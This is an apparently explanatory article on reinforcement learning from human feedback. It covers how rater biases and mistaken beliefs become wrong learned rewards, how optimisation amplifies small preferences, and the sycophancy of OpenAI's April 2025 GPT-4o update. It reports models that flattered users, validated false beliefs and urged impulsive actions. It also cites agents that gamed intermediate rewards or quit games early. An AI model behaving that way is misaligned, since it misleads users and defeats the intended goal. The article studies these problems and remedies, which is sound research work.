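# How Human Biases in Feedback Mislead Learning Agents, and How Agents Should Weigh Human Preferences Against Optimality

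## What does an agent learn when it learns from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two of the agent's actions or answers and picks the better one. A program fits a scoring rule to thousands of these choices, and the agent then trains to score well under that rule. Engineers have applied the method to simulated robots, video games and, since 2019, language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT.

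People make mistakes when they judge an agent's behaviour, and those mistakes affect what the agent learns. Random errors cancel out over many judgements, but errors that all lean in one direction remain and can lead the agent to pursue something nobody wanted. A separate problem arises when the agent calculates that one behaviour is best but the people around it prefer or expect another. Understanding either problem requires knowing exactly what training extracts from a person's choice.

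### A robot with parcels to deliver

A robot that carries parcels around an office building is an *agent*. At any moment it is in some *state* (where it stands, what it carries, how full its battery is) and takes an *action*, such as driving forward, waiting or calling the lift. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *dynamics* give the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They include the robot's own abilities, such as whether its badge opens the service door. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, and the *return* is the total of those numbers over a whole trip.

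Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current edition dates from September 2026, writes the probability of a whole trip τ as

p(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ₀ gives the chance of each starting state, π is the policy, and the last factor is the dynamics. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a short errand, γ can be 1.

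Suppose the designer awards 10 points for a delivered parcel and deducts 1 for every minute taken and 4 each time somebody has to step aside. The route through the lobby takes three minutes, and at busy hours one person on average has to step aside, so its expected return is 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. The service corridor takes five minutes and is empty, so its return is 10 − 5 = 5, and the best policy uses the corridor. On a Sunday the lobby is empty too, so its return rises to 7 and the best policy uses the lobby. The best route changes because the dynamics change, while the reward function stays the same. So a person who wants exactly the right things can still pick the wrong route if they are mistaken about what will happen on it.

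The reward function is hard to write. The designer guessed that making one person step aside is as bad as four minutes' delay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that chased intermediate rewards without achieving the actual goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. In many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024). A person could demonstrate the task instead, but then the agent needs good demonstrations and struggles to do better than the demonstrator. Comparisons are attractive mainly because judging two attempts is much easier than performing one well.

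### From choices to a learned reward

Training begins with a person comparing two examples of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked non-experts to compare trajectory segments, which are short stretches of an agent's observations and actions. The segments generally began from different states, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates what a comparison means. If the agent has to reach a particular office, a clip that starts two metres from it may look better only because of where it starts. With language models, the rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt.

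The record of each choice holds very little information. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, but Lambert notes that its training still reduced every judgement to "A" or "B". The chosen answer also only has to be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

To get from choices to numbers, engineers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Write each strength as exp(β r), where r is the item's reward, and divide top and bottom by A's strength. The result is

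P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

For a segment of robot behaviour, r(A) is the total reward over the segment, as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes. A language model's answer usually gets a single score. When β, the *rationality parameter*, is 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either item, and when β is large, the rater picks the higher-reward item almost every time.

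Now a fit. A hundred raters watch clip A, in which the robot takes the service corridor, and clip B, in which it goes through the lobby. Seventy-three prefer A. Set β = 1 and call the unknown difference in reward Δ. The usual training loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded choice:

L(Δ) = −0.73 log logistic(Δ) − 0.27 log logistic(−Δ)

The loss is 0.69 at Δ = 0, falls to 0.58 at Δ = 1, and rises to 0.67 at Δ = 2. Setting the derivative to zero gives logistic(Δ) = 0.73, so Δ = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99. A 73% majority therefore corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. The agent can recover the strength of the preference from the proportion of people who disagreed, even though no single "A" or "B" contained it.

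Only differences between rewards have meaning, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. The estimated difference also depends on β, because the model multiplies the two together. With β = 2, the same 73 votes would give a difference of 0.5. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful rater who sees a small difference from a careless one who sees a large difference. The standard loss for language models omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

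Engineers fit one neural network to all the comparisons so that it can score behaviour no one has judged. The network's weights define the *learned reward*. Under the model of how people choose, if A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, then A must score 2 more than C, and 88% of raters should prefer A to C. Whether people choose this consistently is an empirical question. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces reward with regret, a measure of how far behaviour falls short of its alternatives.

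### From a learned reward to a policy

The agent now trains against the learned reward as if it were the real one. The robot tries routes, the network scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. In the 2017 work, raters kept supplying new comparisons while the agent trained. In the simpler recipe for language models, the raters finish before this training starts. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the learned reward as a surrogate for a human reward that remains unknown.

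Language models also simplify the problem. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends there, so in the standard set-up the training problem has no dynamics to speak of. (The answer may still have consequences, of course, once a user acts on it.)

A learned reward is trustworthy only near the behaviour that people actually compared. Designers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL: the average, over the trained policy's own outputs, of log(π/π_ref). With a weight η on this KL penalty, the policy maximises

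E[r(y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an answer or a route. Papers on language models often write the weight as β, which invites confusion with the rationality parameter. The two are unrelated: one is an assumption about people, the other a setting that the designer picks.

This objective has an exact solution, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) contains a short derivation. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

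r(y) − η(log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/η) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up. The trained policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/η). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a neater proof. It rewrites the objective as η log Z − η KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the one and only optimum. The formula is older than its use here. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and concludes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

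In the earlier example of the two routes, the corridor's reward is 1 higher than the other route's, and the reference policy takes each route half the time.

| Penalty weight η | Share of trips through the corridor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

At η = 1, the robot splits its trips in the same proportion as the raters split their votes. With a weaker penalty, it almost always takes the route that a modest majority of raters preferred. The result also depends on the reference policy. If that policy had used the corridor on one trip in a hundred, the robot would use it on under 3% of trips at η = 1. If the reference policy had never used the corridor, no reward, however large, would make the robot use it. These figures describe the mathematical optimum, which a neural network only approaches after finite training.

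The solution also permits a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging it gives the reward as η log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for both answers to a prompt. The constant cancels when the two rewards are subtracted, so one can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the choices directly. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. The reward is still implicit in the policy, fitted to the same judgements.

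### From robots and games to language models

In the early versions, people supplied the reward themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues describe TAMER, a 2009 method in which a person scored the agent's actions as it took them. They date the use of comparisons to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. The 2017 work added deep neural networks. Its agents learned Atari games and simulated locomotion without access to the reward function, using human feedback on about 0.1% of their interactions with the environment.

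Researchers began training language models on human preferences in 2019, at first for tasks such as summarising. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set what Lambert treats as the canonical recipe. OpenAI trained the model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI said it trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

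Preference feedback no longer dominates post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a finished model. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training". Other pieces include imitation of examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and for agents. Open-ended tasks can also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that another language model marks each criterion and a program adds up the marks into a reward.

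Preference feedback is left to cover tone, style, helpfulness and other qualities that have no answer key. Kim and colleagues argue that reliance on human feedback is growing because so many realistic language tasks have no reliable verifier. Without one, raters' judgements can't be checked automatically either. Language models now produce preference judgements too, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and model feedback in the latest models is unknown.

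### Noise and bias

In the Bradley-Terry model, all disagreement comes from *noise* in the raters' judgements, meaning random error that favours neither side on average. *Bias* is systematic error that pushes judgements in one direction, so it does not average out when the model is fitted.

Suppose the corridor really is better by 1, and β = 1. A hundred comparisons give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of about 0.23, and ten thousand reduce the error to about 0.02. If the raters are much noisier, say β = 0.2, only 55% of them choose the corridor. That is still a majority, so the agent can learn that the corridor is better, but it needs more comparisons to do so.

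Now suppose the raters want the same things as before but wrongly believe that the service door often jams. This error in their *believed dynamics* takes 1.5 off the value they see in the corridor, so the apparent difference is now −0.5 and 38% choose the corridor. Ten thousand comparisons will give a very precise estimate of −0.5, and more data will further reduce the uncertainty around that wrong value.

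*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) draws the same contrast in simulation, using demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learning algorithm assumed a noisily optimal human, but some simulated humans underestimated how often the environment would move them in an unintended direction. Others discounted the future so heavily that they preferred a nearby waypoint to the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew with the gap between the assumed and actual behaviour.

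Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, nevertheless found that most methods for learning from human feedback assume noise without bias. They called this assumption plainly wrong and said it survives mainly because it keeps the learning problem tractable. They also object that such models are static. A single β for everybody can't represent differences in what experts and novices judge reliably, or changes in a rater's energy and knowledge over a session.

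### What "what the human wants" can mean

When people say that an agent should do what humans want, they conflate two things that differ in the jamming door example. The rater's choice of the lobby clip is the *stated preference*, and it is the only input to the fit. The *goal* behind that choice is for parcels to arrive promptly without anyone being pushed out of the way. Given how the door really works, the corridor serves that goal better at busy hours.

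A receptionist who works beside the robot but has no part in its training is an *observer*. She has an *expectation* that the robot will come through the lobby and stop at her desk, as couriers always have. The *explicability* of the robot's behaviour is how closely it matches such expectations. People may expect a behaviour without wanting it. Kaufmann and colleagues point to evidence that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer a machine to adopt, so even their own habits are an uncertain guide to what they would like from a robot.

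The *objective that the designer wrote* can leave out something important. Suppose the designer forgot the 4-point penalty for making people step aside. The lobby then scores 7 and the corridor 5 even at the busiest hour, so the robot drives into the crowd. Learning from preferences still requires a written objective, but a less direct one: maximise the learned reward minus η times the divergence from the reference policy. The designer still chooses the loss, β and η.

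A behaviour is optimal only relative to some standard. The lobby route is optimal for the rater's stated preference, the lobby route with a stop at the desk for the receptionist's expectation, the lobby route at full speed for the faulty objective, and the corridor for the goal. An agent calculates its best behaviour from its learned reward and its own model of the dynamics. If a robot learns its reward from people who distrust the door, it will calculate that the lobby is best even when its model correctly predicts that the door will work.

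The goal is the hardest of these to identify. Metz and colleagues warn that a "true" reward function may not exist, especially where the only test is subjective and perhaps inconsistent taste. They give the example of a household robot that, even after general training, has to learn where its particular owners like things put away. In such cases, there may be several acceptable goals, or one that the owners have only partly worked out.

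Still, *deviation* needs a fixed meaning, and a useful one is departure from the intended purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues use the word this way for behaviour that maximises the specified reward but misses the objective its designers intended. By this definition, the robot that speeds through the crowded lobby deviates, however many points it earns. The robot in the service corridor does not deviate, even though it goes against the rater's choice and surprises the receptionist.

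## How does a biased judgement become a wrong goal, and why can training enlarge it?

A delivery robot on a university campus is fully waterproof, but a person who watches it in the rain thinks the water may damage it and prefers it to stay under cover. The robot may learn from this feedback that covered routes are valuable in themselves and keep to them even when the sun is out. Gong (2022) uses this example in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, a doctoral dissertation on mistaken beliefs about robots, to explain how feedback can mislead an agent. Gong gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

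### A bonus for shelter

Suppose the open route takes 5 minutes and the covered route 8. The rater wants parcels to arrive quickly and cares about nothing else, so each minute costs one point. She also believes that an open route in the rain carries a 20% risk of damage, which would cost 50 minutes. In the rain she therefore values the routes at

open: −5 − 0.2 × 50 = −15

covered: −8

and prefers the covered route by 7 points. Her reasoning is sound, given what she believes. If she knew that the robot was waterproof, she would prefer the open route by 3.

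The learning program uses the true dynamics, in which rain does no damage. Counting only minutes, it would score the unsheltered option −5 and the sheltered one −8, which contradicts her choices. The program can adjust only the reward function, so it has to explain her choices by changing the rewards. If the function has a term for shelter, the fit sets that term to 10, which raises the sheltered option to 2, 7 points above the other. The program now rewards shelter itself because of harm she wrongly expected from the rain.

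In sunshine, the rater doesn't fear damage and would send the robot by the open route. The robot still gets 10 points for shelter, so it takes a covered route whenever that adds less than 10 minutes. If the open route takes 5 minutes and the covered one 14, the robot scores them at −5 and −4 and wastes nine minutes on the covered route. A robot that copied the rater's choices would make mistakes only in the rain.

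The program can infer the figure of 10 from comparisons between detours of different lengths. With β = 1, the rater accepts a 9-minute detour in 73% of rainy comparisons and an 11-minute detour in 27%. A rater who truly valued shelter at 10 points would produce exactly the same percentages, so the model fits the data as well as it could, and the training loss doesn't reveal the error. More data of the same kind entrench the error, as they did when raters wrongly believed that the service door jammed.

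Comparisons made in sunshine would help, but how much depends on the reward function. Suppose half the comparisons of the original two routes come from sunny days and the function still has only one term for shelter. The best compromise is then a bonus of about 3.1, which makes the two routes score almost equally in any weather. If the function instead has separate terms for shelter in rain and shelter in sun, the fitted bonuses are 10 and 0. The robot then matches the rater's choices in both rain and sun, but it still wastes three minutes on each wet trip.

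Gong claims that a reward learned this way mixes a person's objectives with her beliefs about the dynamics. Two teachers who want the same things for a student will still teach differently if they disagree about what the student can do. Gong also describes a robot vacuum cleaner designed to avoid hardwood floors, where it gets stuck. An owner who doesn't know this may give a low rating to a sensible run that skipped her hardwood living room. If she believes the machine can clean only one room at a time, she may give a high rating to a run in which it got stuck there and slowly cleaned the floor. In some of Gong's experiments, the learned preferences were the opposite of the true ones.

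### Random mistakes keep the sign

Now take a rater who knows that the robot is waterproof. The true difference of 3 in favour of the open route means that she picks it 95% of the time. Suppose a faulty button flips 20% of her labels at random. The open route's recorded share falls to

0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.77

which corresponds to a difference of about 1.2. The robot still prefers the open route, and it would do so at any flip rate below one half.

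Noise like this does harm. With 20% of labels flipped, no difference can appear larger than log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, so a nuisance and a catastrophe may look almost equally bad. But an engineer who knows the flip rate can correct for it, working back from the observed 77% to the original 95%, and from there to the true difference of 3. To correct for the shelter bonus, she would have to know what the rater falsely believes and how strongly.

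Checking raters against one another doesn't solve this either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes a way to audit feedback, points out that shared working conditions may push many raters in the same direction, in which case quality control based on agreement leaves the bias in. If nine in ten raters on the campus distrust electronics in the rain, a filter for agreement discards the tenth, who has read the manual and trusts them.

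### How large can the error become?

In the covered-route example, an imagined loss of 10 produced a spurious reward of 10. Errors in a person's beliefs need not produce proportionate errors in the reward.

Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the irrationality and once with the default assumption that people are noisily rational. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their grid examples, a short-sighted person sees only the nearer of two rewards and walks to it. A far-sighted person would do the same only if the farther reward were not much larger, so a program that assumes far-sightedness underestimates the farther reward.

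No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied this for rewards inferred from demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the real person's action distribution and the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

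Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, however small the permitted error in the human model, one can construct a person whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half of the largest possible squared distance. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines which end of the scale is better. The program observes the person choosing 1 and infers that she prefers the high end. She actually prefers the low end, but she overvalues a tiny range of actions around the observed one by a factor of a billion. The range is so narrow that her overall behaviour barely differs from the model's. They consider this case contrived because the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the data.

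Their second theorem limits the damage under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward parameter rises, an action that has begun to lose its appeal must not regain it. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average runs over the states that the person actually visits, and c measures how sharply the likelihood of a choice falls as the parameter moves away from its best value. Improving the human model lowers this ceiling on the reward error. Perfectly ordinary problems can break the condition, however. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when the parameter lies between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

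For mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, they also bound the KL divergence itself, by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total error in the believed transition probabilities. Their own grid experiments had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the bound 75,000 × Δ. Even an error of 0.01 gives a ceiling of 750, in a problem where the unknown parameter lay somewhere between 1 and 4. So the bound is linear but far too loose to reassure anyone about a particular robot, and the practical case rests on the experiments.

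Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. Besides running simulations, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from these flights. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then blended a near-optimal pilot with a model trained to imitate the players, and used the blend as the program's assumption about how people fly. As the imitation model's share grew, the error in the inferred location fell, and no small error in the assumption produced a terrible estimate.

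Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured reward error, which was by the distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces an enormous distance but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Reversing the signs of a reward function with tiny values produces a tiny distance but makes the agent do the opposite. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that equals zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also note that in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume a single best one. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the reward.

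Part of the disagreement comes from how much the learner has to infer. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the program estimates one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, which is closer to the case of a neural network that scores arbitrary answers. Neither analysis covers comparisons directly, so they give reasons for concern about RLHF but don't measure how large the error would be.

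The harm also depends on the agent's next environment. Hong and colleagues note that some environments magnify small disagreements between the learned and true rewards. On a sunny campus, the robot's shelter bonus of 10 causes no delay if every covered detour adds at least 11 minutes, but it delays each trip by almost 10 minutes if the detours add slightly less than 10.

### How training enlarges a slight preference

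Optimisation can also make an agent's behaviour far more one-sided than the opinions it learned from. The robot, for example, used the corridor on almost every trip because 73% of raters preferred it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong.

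Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can agree with it or correct it. If 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.5. Before training, the model agrees 40% of the time. With η = 0.1, the exp(reward/η) weighting in the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁵, or about 148. The odds rise from 0.67 to 99, so the trained model agrees 99% of the time. With η = 0.5 it would agree 64% of the time, and with η = 1 only 52%.

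Shapira and colleagues state the general rule as a covariance. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Then

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/η)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/η). Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers carry more of this exponential weight, on average, than correcting ones. If m₁ and m₀ are the average weights in the two groups, and p is the share of agreement before training, the result is easier to read as odds:

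odds after training = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

Reversing the sign of the advantage brings agreement down to 0.4% in the example, so optimisation will enlarge a preference for correction just as readily. The change also depends on how unsure the model was before training, because it scales with p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely immune. At η = 0.1, however, it would have to be very confident, because a model that agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time before training would still agree 60% of the time afterwards.

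When the KL penalty is strong, exp(r/η) is close to 1 + r/η, and the rule reduces to a comparison of average rewards:

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / η

This is the *mean-gap condition*. At η = 1, the example gives 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, which correctly predicts a rise from 40% to 52%. At η = 0.1, the formula predicts an impossible rise of 120 percentage points, so it works only for gentle optimisation.

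Under stronger optimisation, a few exceptional answers can determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth, a more tactful one, scores 3. The mean reward favours agreement by 0.7. Starting from 40%, agreement rises to 45% at η = 2 but falls to 11% under the stronger optimisation of η = 0.5, because the trained policy then mostly produces the tactful corrections. The reverse can happen if a few flattering answers receive very high scores.

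Shapira and colleagues find the same pattern in best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer scores above every correcting one, the program returns an agreeing answer whenever the model writes at least one. A model that agrees 40% of the time would then return an agreeing answer 87% of the time with N = 4 and 98% with N = 8. The size of the reward advantage makes no difference, because the program selects by rank alone.

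### When do biased raters create the gap?

Optimisation enlarges a reward gap that already exists in the learned reward, and that gap comes from the comparisons used to train it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the mean reward gap equals the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer.

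The average log-odds that raters prefer agreement can be negative even when agreement wins most of the votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 65% of the time, and the tenth is so servile that it wins only once in 500 comparisons. Agreement still wins about 59% of the votes overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.62 − 0.1 × 6.21, or about −0.06, so gentle optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. Counting how often raters prefer agreement is therefore not quite enough to predict what training will do.

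Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the proof needs a margin for error. Suppose all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model is wrong by 2 percentage points on average. The reward gap can then fall short of the average log-odds by at most 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22, so an average log-odds of 0.5 still guarantees a positive gap. Without a limit on the model's error, the two can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which the average log-odds is +0.32 and the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

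This bias doesn't consistently favour any political or factual position. Studies of real feedback suggest that many raters like to see users affirmed. Such raters will favour one answer when the user holds a view and the opposite answer when the user rejects it, so a dataset that covers both sides of every controversy can still produce a reward for agreement.

Raters might also favour an answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because the rater and the user then have the same beliefs.

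### Tests on users with mistaken beliefs

To find out how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored the answers with three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, that were trained on human comparisons.

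On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average agreeing answer scored higher than the average correction. The proportion was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were not clearly better. On most prompts, though, the reward favoured correction, so the mechanism described above would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

These percentages depend partly on how the researchers produced the answers. A model instructed to support the user may also write more warmly or with fewer hedges, and a reward model may score that style higher whatever the content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also don't clearly involve a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

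They next tested whether the gap predicts what optimisation does. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing answers scored higher on average, then applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. They used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers, so the test establishes that a gap measured on staged answers also holds for a model's ordinary ones. Separately, they found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. That comparison covers a single pair of models, and the experiments never measured the raters' own bias, so the claim that biased raters produce a biased reward still rests on the theorems.

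### A penalty for agreement

The same analysis suggests a remedy. Shapira and colleagues require that training should not make the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. Among all policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The answer is ordinary training with an altered reward, r − κA, on prompts that contain a false belief. The penalty κ multiplies the average weight of agreeing answers by exp(−κ/η), and it has to bring that weight down to the level of the correcting answers. This gives

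κ = η log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if agreement would not have increased anyway. In the main example κ = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 40%. In the example with the rare tactful corrections, κ is about 0.4 at η = 2 and zero at η = 0.5, so a developer who changes the KL weight has to recalculate the penalty.

The model still agrees with 40% of the user's false beliefs because the penalty only undoes the increase. Removing the remaining agreement would take a stronger penalty, and the proof that the penalty is the smallest sufficient correction would no longer apply.

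A separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts, which limits agreement only on average. For example, two equally common prompts might both start at 40% agreement, with reward gaps of 0.5 and 0.1. At η = 0.1, a shared penalty of about 0.35 keeps the average at 40%, but the trained model agrees 75% of the time on the first prompt and 5% on the second.

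The hardest practical problem is detecting agreement. The developer needs a program that can tell whether an answer endorses the user's view, and must also know which views are false. If the penalty also applies when users are right, the model learns to contradict them. An answer can endorse a belief by omission, and a strongly optimised policy may find forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

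More recently, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built a reward from a rubric of weighted items. It fitted the weights to preference labels from Gemma, a language model instructed to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet sycophancy received a positive weight. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the trained model's assessment of a text depended less on whether the user had said they liked it. They also fitted a version in which undesirable items could never receive a positive weight.

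The positive weight complicates Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that their analysis favours replacing human judgements with explicit rules or oversight by other models, to avoid inheriting the raters' biases. Here a model applied explicit rules, and a reward for sycophancy still appeared. A rubric at least makes the unwanted weight visible, so a developer can change it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

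On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

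OpenAI published two explanations. In one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April in a forum copy (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation mentions that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, but not whether the update changed how it uses them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

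The theory shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than correction. If the ratings make up 30% of the combined reward, correction scores 0.06 higher overall, but if they make up 45%, agreement does. With η = 0.1, a model that initially agrees 40% of the time would end up agreeing 27% of the time at the 30% weight and 55% at the 45% weight.

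OpenAI's accounts are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it. The company called its diagnosis an "early assessment". Neither account gives rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or reports a training run that left out only the ratings. OpenAI made several changes at once, and it said that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. ChatGPT's ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, which Shapira and colleagues expect to be the worst arrangement, but OpenAI published no comparison with independent raters.

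The accounts are stronger evidence about why the testing failed. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. It also tried the new version with a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, a trial that relies on them will tend to approve an overly agreeable model. Still, user feedback was among the signals that OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it recognised the problem.

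## Which biases have been measured in real feedback?

OpenAI believed that its users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers, but it published no measurement of how strongly. To measure a bias, researchers must either have people judge the same behaviour under different conditions or use a task whose correct answer the researchers already know. Several experiments have used video games and driving simulators, where the researchers control what a rater sees. In some of the same papers, researchers also simulate the feedback with a program and choose how biased it is. These simulations can show how a bias would affect an agent, but not how biased people are.

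### Ratings after a better or worse agent

Engineers who trained agents on live human ratings noticed early on that the ratings drifted. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2002 system whose users gave exponentially fewer rewards as the agent improved. Boredom could explain the decline, but Ramesh and colleagues tested another explanation, the *contrast effect*, in which a judgement shifts away from whatever the judge saw just before. Psychologists had already found this effect in Olympic scores, essay marks and speed dating.

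In six randomised trials, 900 crowd workers (150 per trial) watched recordings of agents playing the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, and rated each game from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). One group first saw a beginner agent, which scored about a tenth as much as a fully trained one. Another group first saw a fully trained agent. Both groups then rated the same middling agent, and a control group saw only middling agents.

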